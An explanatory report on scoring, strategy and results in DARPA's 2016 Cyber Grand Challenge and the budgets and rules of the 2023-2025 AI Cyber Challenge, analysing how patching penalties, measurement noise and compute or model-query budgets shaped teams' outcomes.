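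The zero score was meant to represent the harm of an outage and to stop teams from constantly replacing their programs as a defense. It also applied when a team withdrew a bad patch, since restoring the original program counted as another replacement. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow. Team Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime, nearly 7% of its final score.

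### When a patch paid for itself

Suppose a service is in play for 15 rounds and its owner never successfully attacks another team. Without a patch, the service scores 1 point in each round when a rival attacks it successfully and 2 points in every other round. If attacks succeed in k rounds, its total is 30 − k. With a perfect patch installed at once, it scores 2 points in 14 rounds and 0 in the other, totaling 28. The patch therefore raises the total only if attacks would otherwise have succeeded in more than 2 of the 15 rounds, or 13%.

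If the patch also adds enough overhead to cut availability to 0.9, each of the 14 rounds is worth 1.8 points, for a total of 25.2. The patch raises the total score only if attacks would have succeeded without it in more than 4.8 of the 15 rounds, or 32%.

More generally, if a service is in play for n rounds and a patch leaves its availability at a, the break-even share of rounds is 2 − 2a(n − 1)/n.

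| Availability after the patch | 10 rounds in play | 15 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 51% | 45% |

Each service was guaranteed at least ten rounds, but the totals that fuzyll calculated imply that the average service was in play for about 17. The round lost to patching mattered less the longer a service ran, but a patch's overhead reduced the owner's score in every round. A patch that cut availability to 0.5 could never raise the owner's score, because the patched service would score 1 in a normal round, the same as an unpatched service under attack.

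The calculation assumes that the patch stops every attack, that no attack succeeds before DARPA installs the patch, and that an unpatched service has an availability of exactly 1. If the first two assumptions are false, patching becomes less attractive. The calculation also assumes that the owner attacks nobody. If a team successfully attacked the same number of rivals in every round, every figure in the comparison would rise by the same factor and the break-even share would stay the same.

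It also counts only the owner's points, although the teams were competing for rank. A patch that stopped a rival's attack took up to a third of a point per round away from that rival, so a team close to that rival in the standings had some reason to patch even below the break-even share.

The teams' biggest difficulty was guessing how often attacks would succeed. Team Shellphish considered never patching, patching when attacked, patching after launching its own attack on the same service, and always patching. It chose to patch nearly everything because it expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, roughly the share that teams had crashed in the qualifier. But teams proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, according to Price and colleagues, so patching the other 62 could only lose points.

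Other teams guessed differently. One replaced a program only after seeing signs of a break-in. Another replaced about half of its programs whether or not anyone had attacked them. Price and colleagues argue that the best approach was to wait for a successful attack and then patch. If a CRS noticed an attack in one round and submitted a patch in the next, it would lose one point while the patch was pending and two more to downtime. If the patch was perfect and the attacks would otherwise have continued, patching would be worthwhile whenever more than three rounds remained.

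That advice depends on noticing the attack, though, which Team Shellphish found very difficult. DARPA told each CRS when its programs crashed, but a crash did not reliably indicate a successful attack. Replaying the recorded traffic to check was also hard because the services behaved in complicated ways. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, the team considered relying on its own exploits instead of detecting attacks, since other systems could probably exploit any service that Mechanical Phish could. Hours before the final, the team decided against this and chose to patch everything.

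### Network filters and shared machines

Teams could also defend a service without changing its program. DARPA gave each team a network filter that inspected traffic to the team's services and could block or alter it according to rules the CRS supplied. New filter rules caused one round of downtime, as a new program did, and rivals could inspect them too. Any delay the rules caused also counted toward overhead. Price and colleagues had added wall-clock time to the formula because they expected teams to move heavy computation from their programs into the filter.

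All but two teams avoided filters. Some told the organizers afterward that they could not predict how much a filter would slow their services and feared a heavy penalty. The few filters that ran were very simple and cut off connections containing data that looked like a reference to the magic page, the block of secret data that some proofs tried to steal.

TECHx was one of the two teams. For one round, Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* lists new TECHx filters and programs for two services. Lunge Technology's record of another round lists both for a third service. Introducing a filter and a program together was sensible, because they could share one round of downtime.

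All of a team's services shared one filter device, so a badly written rule for one service could slow down the others. One competitor discovered this in testing by overloading the device, and asked DARPA for a separate virtual filter for each service. DARPA refused, replying that heavy load and competition for resources were "real world constraints" and had always been part of capture the flag. In the contest rules, DARPA had promised the viewpoint of a real network defender, who has one security device and one machine to protect, and it would not make the contest less realistic at a late stage.

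The services also shared a machine, which caused more trouble than the filters did. In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched the service NRFIN_00066. The measured performance of all its other patched services then dropped sharply. In response, it withdrew every patch, which caused more downtime. According to fuzyll's table, Mechanical Phish's score fell from 2,792 points in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40 and took three more rounds to recover. Two other teams told Team Shellphish that they had seen similar interference.

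One team found a way to slow its rivals' services. After its proof had broken into a service and scored, it put that service into an endless loop, which took processor time away from the victim's other services. Victims would have struggled to find the cause, because the slow services were not the ones under attack.

To prevent flooding, DARPA had already limited each team to ten attempts per round against each service of each rival. It also stopped any run of a service after 15 seconds, so ten successful attempts could waste at most 150 seconds of processor time per round on each service attacked. Price and colleagues did not measure whether the tactic lowered anyone's score. They think it had merit because at least two teams seriously slowed their own services by accident with flawed patches.

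### What attackers paid

Attackers faced no comparable penalties. A failed proof lost no points, and a team could replace one proof with another without downtime. DARPA neither measured nor penalized any slowdown that attacks caused. Some teams sent generic proofs whenever they had nothing better. One team's generic proof guessed the contents of the magic page and was right once. Even failed attacks had some value, because the target had to analyze the extra traffic and could miss a real attack hidden in it.

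Finding a flaw and building an exploit still took time on the team's rack, but the only risk in using the exploit was that a victim might copy it from the recorded traffic. Team Shellphish saw this as the only reason to hold back, but it could not tell which rivals already had an exploit of their own, so it attacked as early and as often as possible.

The rules did favor defense in one respect. At full availability, a successful attack on one rival earned the attacker at most a third of a point, while the victim lost at least a full point. But a defender with no successful attacks of its own lost 2 points for a round of downtime, twice what it lost for a round under successful attack. An outage may well be worse than a brief intrusion for a web shop, but it may be much less serious for a hospital whose patient records are at risk.

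The organizers' argument that the limits were realistic is convincing for overhead. Price and colleagues point out that many security products have failed to catch on because they slowed programs down. Even Team Shellphish agrees that the game needed some penalty for patching, since very simple changes to a program can break an exploit.

It is less convincing for the amount of downtime. One round is about 7% of the life of a service that is in play for 15 rounds. A real server that runs all year and goes down for five minutes to install a patch loses about 0.001% of the year. Using the game's values for an outage and an intrusion, that patch would be worthwhile if it prevented more than ten minutes of successful attack. Real patches have other drawbacks, such as the staff time and testing they require. The lost round could stand in for some of these, but DARPA did not derive it from any estimate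 of them.

DARPA's rules included several of the losses that real defenders face but left out most of the risks of a real attack. An intruder who fails may alert the target, lose access or end up in court. DARPA also determined how large the defenders' losses would be. If it had kept each service in play for 30 rounds instead of 15, the break-even share for a perfect patch would have fallen from 13% to 7% with no change in the seven systems' abilities.

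## What the 2016 results showed about attack and defense

ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, won the 2016 final with 270,042 points, 3% more than the runner-up and 14% more than the team in last place. The systems differed much more in how many of their attacks succeeded. Team Shellphish tallied these successes, counting one each time a proof worked against one rival's service in one round.

| Team | System | Final score | Successful attacks | Services it broke into | Own services rivals broke into |
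|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure | Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| TECHx | Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Shellphish | Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| DeepRed | Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| CodeJitsu | Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| CSDS | Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| Disekt | Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish made 18 times as many successful attacks as Jima, but its score was only 3% higher. The two systems ran on identical hardware, but their teams differed in size. Two people at the University of Idaho built Jima, while Shellphish, which built Mechanical Phish, grew to 13 people.

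### Proofs and patches

The systems proved 20 of the 82 challenge sets vulnerable. On average, between two and three systems broke into each of the 20, and Mechanical Phish broke into 15 of them. Auto's *DARPA CGC Recap* quotes a mailing-list post in which Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, said that most of the flaws were stack overflows and that at least five of the 20 services had flaws their authors had not intended. The flaw in the cadet's palindrome checker was also a stack overflow.

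Some of the successful attacks were probably copies, because each CRS could record the attacks on its own services and reuse them. A system that broke into a service had therefore not necessarily found the flaw itself. Aitel (2017), in the same discussion, complained that this mixes up the flaws the systems found with those they saw in other systems' attacks.

A system demonstrated a version of "crackaddr," a bug in the mail program Sendmail that researchers had written papers about because automatic tools kept missing it. Mike Walker, DARPA's program manager, told Communications of the ACM that this was "a huge thing."

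DARPA had recreated other famous flaws. Six of the seven systems patched the one behind SQL Slammer, a worm that infected 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003, and six proved it, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. Six also patched Heartbleed, a flaw that leaked secrets from web servers, but only one proved it. General protections let a system patch a flaw it had never found, but it had to find a flaw to prove it.

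The systems were fast. According to the public score files, they successfully attacked two services in round 2, the third round played, which ended less than 20 minutes after the start. By the end of the contest, they had written 421 new pieces of security software, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Where the points went

The teams' scores can be roughly broken down by cause. The final had 1,422 service-rounds, each being one service in play for one round. On DARPA's published scale, a team that neither attacked, patched nor suffered a successful attack would have earned 200 points per service-round, or 284,400 in all. A team lost 100 points for each service-round in which it suffered a break-in and gained at most 33 for each successful attack. The rest of the gap between 284,400 and a team's actual score must come from downtime, slow or broken patches, and errors in DARPA's measurements.

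| Team | Gained by attacking (at most) | Lost to rivals' attacks | Lost to downtime, overhead and faults (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure | 6,000 | 16,000 | 5,000 |
| TECHx | 7,000 | 6,000 | 23,000 |
| Shellphish | 13,000 | 7,000 | 37,000 |
| DeepRed | 9,000 | 9,000 | 33,000 |
| CodeJitsu | 13,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| CSDS | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Disekt | 7,000 | 13,000 | 42,000 |

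Most teams lost far more points to the downtime and overhead of their own defenses than to rivals' attacks. ForAllSecure, the exception, lost more to attacks than any other team except CSDS. It won mostly because it patched only ten binaries and so lost very few points to downtime and overhead.

Patching improved security, but it hurt systems' scores because of the penalty DARPA attached to it. In 259 service-rounds, at least one system broke into at least one rival's copy of the service. Rivals broke into Xandra's copy in only 61 of these and Mechanical Phish's in 68, about a quarter of the total, compared with 189 for Jima's. The better defenders therefore seem to have avoided about three quarters of the break-ins that an unprotected machine might have suffered. This comparison slightly overstates their success, since a system that held the only working exploit for a service could not be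 its own victim.

Measurement errors were also large enough to matter. Every team ran the same unpatched program in a service's first round, so every team should have received the same availability score. Team Shellphish found that teams' average scores for those rounds ranged from 0.9985 for CSDS down to 0.9824 for itself. It calculated that if the luckiest and unluckiest teams had traded luck, the change would have closed a 3.2% gap in total score, which is larger than the gap between any two neighboring teams from second place to sixth.

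Giving the teams identical hardware did not guarantee that the scoring machines would treat them identically. Xandra, for example, averaged 0.9973. If it and Mechanical Phish had swapped averages, and the difference had lasted all day, Mechanical Phish would have taken second place by about 200 points and won another $250,000. Mayhem's lead was safe because Xandra had almost no bad luck to make up for.

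In an earlier message, Aitel asked whether the final score was "essentially noise" for the things security people care about, such as whether Mayhem could find kinds of bugs that freely available tools could not. The score was nearly noise as a ranking of technical ability. Aitel also asked whether adding a constraint solver made a fuzzer 10% better or 1% better. Brumley partly answers this for Mayhem, which found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. The split is imprecise because the symbolic tool often steered the fuzzer to the code where the fuzzer then found the bug.

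### What an idle machine would have scored

Team Shellphish recalculated its own result under three other strategies. It replaced its own score and left everyone else's as it was.

| Strategy | Recalculated score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch, but keep attacking | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
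| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

To estimate Mechanical Phish's score if it had never patched, the team assumed that once any system had broken into any rival's copy of a service, Mechanical Phish's copy would fall in that round and every later round until DARPA removed the service. This estimate included the points Mechanical Phish's attacks had earned. The estimate for doing nothing left them out and was 11,387 points lower, which is what the attacks were worth. Patching had lowered Mechanical Phish's score by 12,613 points, so the best attacker in the contest would have scored 1,226 points more by doing nothing.

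A security specialist calculated from the public score files that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500, also enough for third place and $750,000. The specialist gave the idle machine 100 points for a service in each round when any system broke into a rival's copy of it, and 200 points in every other round. This estimate is higher than Team Shellphish's because the specialist assumed the idle machine would recover whenever the attacks paused, while Team Shellphish assumed the attacks would continue. By either estimate, only Mayhem and Xandra beat an idle machine.

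These calculations assume that opponents would have behaved the same way, but in a real game they would have reacted. Some systems may have had exploits that they never sent, or that failed, because every rival had patched the service. An unpatched machine would have been vulnerable to these exploits, but they don't appear in the records of successful attacks. Team Shellphish thinks there were few of them, since Mayhem left most of its services unpatched and attackers could have used almost any exploit they had against it. That argument is fair, but it doesn't cover exploits for the ten binaries that Mayhem did patch.

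Changes in the rivals' scores are a bigger problem for the close results. If Mechanical Phish had patched less, other systems would have broken into it more often and earned more points. In the hypothetical ranking, it finishes first by 1,464 points over Mayhem. At 33 points each, about 44 more successful attacks by Mayhem would have erased that lead.

The idle machine's third place is just as uncertain on Team Shellphish's figures, because it leads the real Mechanical Phish by only 1,226 points, or about 37 successful attacks. Mechanical Phish averaged 67 successful attacks per rival, so it might well have made up the difference if a completely undefended machine had replaced, say, Xandra. The second place for never patching is more secure, with a lead over Xandra of 5,029 points, or about 150 attacks.

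Doing nothing also works only if few other teams attack. If all seven teams had done nothing, they would have tied at 284,400 points, well above the winner's real score. If the systems had broken into 70% of the services, as Team Shellphish had expected, an idle machine would have done badly. The recalculations reflect how rarely attacks succeeded that day and how many points teams lost by patching, so they are not evidence that defense is generally a waste of effort.

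### How Mayhem stalled and still won

Mayhem accidentally came close to testing the idle strategy. It had made 185 successful attacks by round 49 but only two more in the rest of the game.

Vamosi interviewed members of the team about the problem on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, which ForAllSecure produces. They noticed it when a round's data showed no network traffic from Mayhem, which they had designed to send something every round, even if only fake attacks to confuse its rivals. The data for the next two rounds showed no traffic from it either. They could not touch the machine, but they could see that it was still drawing plenty of power, so it was evidently still computing.

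When Mayhem stopped playing, its team asked DARPA to reboot it. DARPA paused the game, audited its equipment and refused. Walker explained that only a failure of the hardware or of DARPA's game software could justify a recovery, and the audit had found neither.

The team never determined the cause. Tyler, a team member, says data seemed to arrive faster than Mayhem could process it. The backlog grew until Mayhem was submitting work for rounds that had already ended, such as round 58 during round 60, and DARPA's interface rejected it. One theory is that a failing disk in the main database machine slowed everything down, but the team had kept few logs. Late in the game, a submission about ten rounds out of date got through because its target service happened to still be in play, which probably explains the two late successes.

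Another member, Ned, thinks the fault appeared only after the system had run for a long time, and the team had never played a practice game that long. DARPA's rehearsals lasted five rounds.

The stall reduced Mayhem's lead surprisingly little. According to the public score files, Mayhem led Xandra by 9,544 points after round 49 and by 8,006 at the end. Only Xandra outscored Mayhem over those last 46 rounds. Mechanical Phish made nearly 200 successful attacks in the same period but scored 2,120 points fewer than Mayhem. Alex Rebert, the captain of Mayhem's team, explains that a system that submitted no patches had no downtime and added no overhead, and that there were few attacks.

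Mayhem would still have finished behind Xandra if it had been idle from the first round, with a score near the calculated 255,678 to 258,500. It built its lead by attacking early and patching sparingly, and the scoring rules then preserved that lead.

### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, DEF CON's organizers invited Mayhem to play in their own capture-the-flag contest against 14 human teams. Walker, the program manager, said in a statement from DARPA (2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

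Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, according to the official results in *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) by the organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS). The team above it had 73,368, and the winner, PPP from Carnegie Mellon University, had 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at many points during the game, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days.

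The organizers had adopted DARPA's game format and special operating system so that a machine could take part, and the human teams had to learn that system. The match was still difficult for Mayhem. Tyler, who also played for PPP, said on another episode of Vamosi's podcast that it had perhaps a dozen programs, all very difficult, whereas most of the programs in DARPA's final had been easy or of medium difficulty. With so few programs, a machine gained little from being able to search 80 at once.

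Mayhem's connection to the game was also faulty. DARPA was worried about leaks and would not share its game software, so the organizers wrote their own version of the interface and had little chance to test it with Mayhem. Their version swapped the sender and receiver in the recorded network traffic, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem on PPP. The human players saw at once that something was wrong and reversed the labels. Mayhem could not interpret the data until Rebert spent a night of the contest writing a fix, after which it found a few more crashes.

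The organizers allowed the fix because they had relaxed the rule against human help. Mayhem therefore did not play entirely on its own, and the technical trouble makes the result a poor measure of what it could do at its best.

Mayhem impressed its opponents at least once. PPP's players had found a flaw that let them write a single zero byte in the wrong place, but they thought it would be very annoying to exploit. George Hotz was still working on it when Mayhem used the same flaw against them. Mayhem's attack changed one byte of an address so that the program restored the wrong variables, which made a further attack possible. PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches, knowing they would contain no back door because some of its own members had built the system.

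Vamosi's guests do not say which computers Mayhem ran on at DEF CON, so it is unclear whether it still had its 64 nodes. Even with a full inventory, we could not judge whether the match was fair. Organizers can easily give two machines equal resources by assigning them identical racks, but people and machines need such different things that there is no obvious unit to equalize.

Money is the most natural measure for comparing the resources of humans and machines. Suppose a human team has 15 members who each work for 30 hours, and their time is worth $100 an hour, for a total of $45,000. Renting the equivalent of Mayhem's rack for 30 hours, at the rate implied by Brumley's Debian study, would cost about $6,500. On running costs alone, fairness would require giving Mayhem about seven racks. But DARPA expected to pay each funded team $1.5 million to build its system, and on that basis Mayhem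 was far more expensive than the human team. One could reply that the humans had spent years learning to hack, and that Mayhem's development cost should be spread over every program it will ever examine. The comparison could change a thousandfold depending on the number of programs.

Giving people and machines equal time would not solve the problem either, because people need sleep and a machine can use every hour. A person, however, can notice that two labels are swapped.

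Brumley's own price comparison has a similar problem. The Debian study spent $21 on computing per exploit, while a hacker called Loki won $145,000 for three exploits at a 2016 contest, or about $48,000 each. This compares a computing cost with prize money, and the ratio of more than 2,000 to one mostly reflects the difference between the targets. Mayhem was free to break whatever it could in Debian, while Loki had to break into Chrome, Edge and Safari, which their makers spend heavily to protect.

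### DARPA's claims about the attacker's advantage

DARPA reported that Walker said on the evening of the final that it had provided "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible." The evidence supports a modest reading of "proof of principle." Seven systems received programs they had never seen, and for more than nine hours they found flaws, built working attacks and produced patches with no human help. Some of the patches stopped real attacks by other machines. Nobody had shown that in public before. Walker compared it to the Wright brothers' short first flight.

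Walker hoped that automation would end attackers' "inherent advantage." The next day he said more cautiously that it "may someday" overcome the "structural advantages of network offense" and give defenders "a chance at a fair fight." The final did not test whether attackers had such an advantage. It also did not show that automation would reduce it, because every system that could patch could also attack, and both abilities relied on the same search for flaws.

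Attackers never broke into 62 of the 82 services, and they succeeded in only 8% of their opportunities, counting each team's copy of each service in each round as one. These figures may partly reflect flaws that were too hard for any of the systems to exploit, rather than successful defense. In the 259 service-rounds where at least one team had a working exploit, attackers broke into 44% of the seven teams' copies. Neither percentage shows how much computing defense took relative to attack, because nobody knows how much went to each.

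The software was also unusual. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2016 systems worked on customized programs for DECREE, the operating system DARPA made for the contest. DECREE had only seven system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, while Linux has hundreds. It also gave programs no way to store files. Many members of Team Shellphish thought this simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible. After the final, Mechanical Phish could handle ordinary Linux programs only if they used a very limited set of system calls.

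Brumley's Debian study is better evidence about real software. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs but only 250 exploits that would give an attacker control of a command line, about one for every 55 bugs. Many of the other bugs may have been harmless, so this ratio doesn't show how often Mayhem failed to exploit a bug that could be exploited. It does suggest that counting crashes is a poor way to judge how much automation helps attackers.

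The final also used only one compute budget, and DARPA never reran it with racks half or twice the size. Final scores would be a poor way to compare such runs, and counting successful attacks would be better. When Mayhem stalled, its 64 nodes suddenly contributed almost nothing to the game. Its successful attacks fell from 185 to two, but its lead over Xandra shrank by only about 33 points a round.

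## Cloud and model budgets in the AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA moved from giving teams identical machines to giving them identical budgets. The 2024 semifinal still used fixed machines, with a small allowance for queries to language models. In the 2025 final, each team could spend up to $85,000 on whatever it liked from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and had a separate $50,000 credit that it could spend only on queries to commercial language models.

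### Three machines and $100 per challenge

Each semifinal team had a cluster of three computers. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), each computer had about 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and 2.4 TB of storage. The 192 virtual processors in each cluster were less than a tenth of the number in a finalist's rack in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, though they were newer and faster.

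The clusters had no internet access, which DARPA expected would make the event fairer, more reliable and less open to attack. DARPA also barred models that teams had trained or tuned themselves, because it wanted to learn what its partner companies' general-purpose models could do. All queries had to pass through a relay server run by the organizers.

Each system had four hours and $100 of model queries for each challenge, as Trail of Bits (2024) explained before the event. According to DARPA (2024), there were five challenge projects, so a team could spend at most $500 on models. Trail of Bits planned around these limits by having models write promising starting inputs for its fuzzer to help it reach flaws sooner. Its system also shifted computing power to the best leads as the four hours passed.

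A proof and a patch were each worth one point before weighting. DARPA then applied a logarithm to the total for proofs, so each additional proof added less than the one before, while every patch added the same amount. It also multiplied a team's score by up to two for finding and fixing many classes of flaw. With such a small budget, a system had good reason to look for new kinds of flaw rather than more of a kind it had already found.

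A patch earned points only if the same system had already proved that the flaw existed. A system that was good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them could therefore earn few points for its patches, no matter how much of its $100 was left. DARPA dropped the proof requirement for the final.

### Larger budgets for seven teams

The final consisted of three unscored practice rounds and one scored round, which opened on June 26, 2025. DARPA left the budgets out of its rules and promised to announce them, along with the number of challenges of each type, at least 30 days before each round. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* gives the figures for the first two practice rounds, and Zhang and colleagues give those for the scored round.

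| Round | Computing | Model queries | Challenges | Time per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 2024 | 3 fixed machines | $100 per challenge | 5 | 4 hours |
| Practice 1, April 2025 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 | 48 hours |
| Practice 2, May 2025 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 15 to 30 | 8 hours for a change, 24 for a full code base |
| Scored round, June 2025 | $85,000 | $50,000 | 53 | 6 hours for a change, 12 for a full code base |

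A published budget for the third practice round is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues write that budgets increased over the practice rounds, so it probably exceeded the $30,000 total of the earlier rounds.

The scored round provided an average of about $1,600 of computing and $940 of LLM credit for each of 53 challenge projects. The LLM credit was about nine times the semifinal amount. The growth in computing is harder to calculate because DARPA put no price on the semifinal machines. Assuming, for illustration, that each machine rented for $3 an hour, three machines for four hours would have cost $36, and the final provided roughly 45 times as much.

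DARPA could afford the larger budgets partly because it had fewer teams. Giving all 42 semifinalists $135,000 each would have cost $5.7 million, while giving it to seven cost at most $945,000. Zhang and colleagues add that with only seven teams to manage, the organizers could let each one set up its own system on Azure instead of confining it to a tightly controlled environment. The organizers also raised the budgets so that a shortage of resources would not limit the techniques teams tried. Trail of Bits welcomed the change, expecting it to produce systems closer to practical security tools than to academic prototypes.

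Zhang and colleagues point out that an individual developer or a small team needs a cheap system that runs on one machine, and that a generous budget gives competitors little reason to build one. They suggest that future contests add a separate track with tight limits.

Five of the challenge projects came without harnesses and were not scored. DARPA provided no extra budget for them, so a system that worked on them had less to spend on the other 48.

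### How DARPA enforced the budgets

Computing and model queries had separate budgets, and a team could not move money between them. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) excluded from the final score anything a system submitted after it exceeded either budget. If a team spent its last dollar of LLM credit in hour 100 and then made one more query, its fuzzers could keep running on its remaining Azure money for the last 43 hours, but the crashes they found would earn no points.

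This rule gave teams a reason to keep some of their budget in reserve. Overspending by a dollar could lose a team days of points, whereas a team with $20,000 left at the end missed only what it might have found by spending that money.

DARPA changed how teams paid for models shortly before the scored round. Its *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), released in March, required teams to open their own accounts with the model companies, pay the bills and claim the money back up to a ceiling. Teams also had to build their own safeguards, because nothing in the contest's software would stop a system from exceeding the ceiling, which could have left its team in debt. By June, DARPA had decided to supply the access keys itself.

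The organizers charged queries at the model companies' public list prices, so a team gained nothing from a private discount. They calculated each team's spending from telemetry, the query records that each team's system sent them. These records were a weak basis for billing, because a logging fault would make spending look lower than it was. Zhang and colleagues found that the records of tokens, the word fragments that companies charge for, were incomplete, and they treat them as a lower bound. But the organizers had issued the access keys, so they could presumably check the totals against the companies' charges.

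DARPA also barred outside computing it had not approved. During a round, a system could reach only the contest's interface, the approved commercial models and whatever it needed to build and run the challenge software. Without this rule, a company with its own data center could have run fuzzers there and spent its Azure budget on other work.

### Development money and custom models

Separately from the budgets for the rounds, DARPA gave each finalist $100,000 of Azure computing to build and test its system. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $50,000 of LLM credit per team for the same purpose, according to DARPA. This development support totaled $250,000 per team, nearly twice the budget for the scored round.

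The development budget still limited how often a team could rehearse at full scale. The model money would have covered three runs at the final's maximum, but the Azure money would have covered only one. The official practice rounds helped because they came with their own budgets.

DARPA lifted the semifinal's ban on custom models. A team could train a model anywhere but had to run it on Azure during the contest. The team needed DARPA's approval at least seven days before a round. It also had to release the model's architecture and weights as open source, and give the organizers the training data and everything else they would need to reproduce the model. DARPA forbade models that worked as lookup tables matching known code bases to their flaws.

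The cost of running a custom model came out of the $85,000 for computing on Azure, so a team that had used up its planned LLM spending could still rent graphics processors and query its own model. Training a model before the round did not count against the round's budget, which favored teams that could pay for it.

Few teams took up the offer. Zhang and colleagues found that two teams tuned open-source models and only one used the result in the final. Team Atlanta had tuned a version of Llama, Meta's open model, to pick out the code its patching software needed to see. Zhang and colleagues explain that tuning was expensive and uncertain and suitable data was hard to get, while writing good prompts for the best commercial models was more predictable. The free credit for commercial models can only have strengthened that preference.

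### Deadlines, points and rate limits

Each challenge had a time limit, so a team could not save a difficult one for later, even with plenty of money. In the scored round, a system had 12 hours for a full code base and six for a change to one. DARPA rejected anything submitted after that. These time limits were shorter than in the second practice round, although the scored round's budget was more than four times as large.

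The 2 points for a proof and the 6 for a patch shrank as the deadline approached:

value = full points × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

| Time since the challenge began | Patch, 6-hour challenge | Patch, 12-hour challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 6 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| 3 hours | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 6 hours | 3 | 4.5 |
| 12 hours | closed | 3 |

Because points fell with time, teams could score more by spending their budgets quickly. Renting ten machines for one hour costs about the same as renting one machine for ten hours. If a flaw takes ten machine-hours of fuzzing to find, and the work divides evenly, ten machines would find it after an hour and earn 1.92 points for the proof on a 12-hour challenge, while a single machine would earn 1.17. Semifinal teams could not do this because their number of machines was fixed at three.

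Submitting patches quickly could also lower a team's score, because DARPA counted redundant patches as errors. Shellphish, for example, held back its patches for at least an hour so that it could work out the smallest set that fixed all the crashes it had found. On a six-hour challenge, an hour's delay lowered the score for each patch by half a point, but submitting fewer redundant patches protected the team's accuracy.

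DARPA penalized inaccurate submissions by multiplying a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost about 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%. Below that, the loss grew quickly. The organizers wanted to allow some experimentation without encouraging teams to submit large numbers of guesses.

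Systems earned further points for linking related findings. A correct link between a proof and a patch added half their combined value, so a flaw that a system proved, patched and linked could be worth 12 points: 2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the link. An incorrect link subtracted as much as a correct one would have added. Judging a warning from another analysis tool was worth up to 1 point, and correctly connecting the warning to a proof and a patch added 3 more.

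The format of the final also made the budget go further, because teams spent it only on finding and repairing flaws and on running the software that did so. A crash was enough for a proof, so no system had to build working attacks, and there were no opponents, so none had to watch for intrusions.

Model companies also limited the number of queries, so a system might have hundreds of dollars left for a challenge and still have to wait while its points declined. DARPA left these rate limits to the companies, which set them separately for each model. Teams could reduce the risk of delays by using models from several companies. Lacrosse, for instance, kept alternative models as fallbacks.

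### How teams planned their spending

Teams lost access to their Azure accounts when a round opened, so each system had to manage its own budget. Teams knew in advance how many challenges to expect, but not which code bases they would involve or exactly when each would arrive. lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls that a system had to be able to run for up to ten days in the final. The final ended after six days, when a system that spread its money evenly over ten would have spent only about 60% of it.

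Team Atlanta divided its money by challenge instead. The team's *Atlantis Infrastructure* describes how its system, Atlantis, started a separate manager on its own machine whenever a challenge arrived. The manager built the software and received a share of the Azure and LLM budgets. It then launched one bug-finding module that handled both C and Java, another specific to the challenge's language, and modules for patching and for judging warnings. Most bug-finding machines varied in size with the challenge's budget, but the C module used a fixed pool of up to 15.

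Each module also got its own access key with a spending limit, so a module that made too many queries could not use up another's budget. Similarly, the separate managers kept a crash on one challenge from stopping work on the rest.

Before the final, the team planned to divide the full $50,000 of LLM credit like this:

| Module | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
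| Bug finding, both languages | $8,839 | $8,839 | $884 | $0 | $18,563 |
| Bug finding, C or Java | $7,425 | $5,569 | $5,569 | $0 | $18,563 |
| Patching | $3,713 | $7,425 | $1,238 | $0 | $12,375 |
| Judging warnings | $75 | $100 | $250 | $75 | $500 |

The plan allotted three times as much money to finding bugs as to patching them, although a patch earned three times as many points as a proof. This makes sense for Team Atlanta's design, in which patching started from a proof, so money for patching was useless until the system had found a bug. Searching a large program can also take many queries that find nothing.

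But with fixed shares, reserved money could go unspent unless the system reassigned it. Eight of the 48 scored challenge projects contained no flaw planted by the organizers, and some modules would inevitably fail on some projects. Mechanical Phish's single job queue had avoided unspent reserves in 2016, but its scheduler could not keep up. Team Atlanta had a similar but milder problem during development, when the software that relayed its model queries fell behind and needed frequent restarts.

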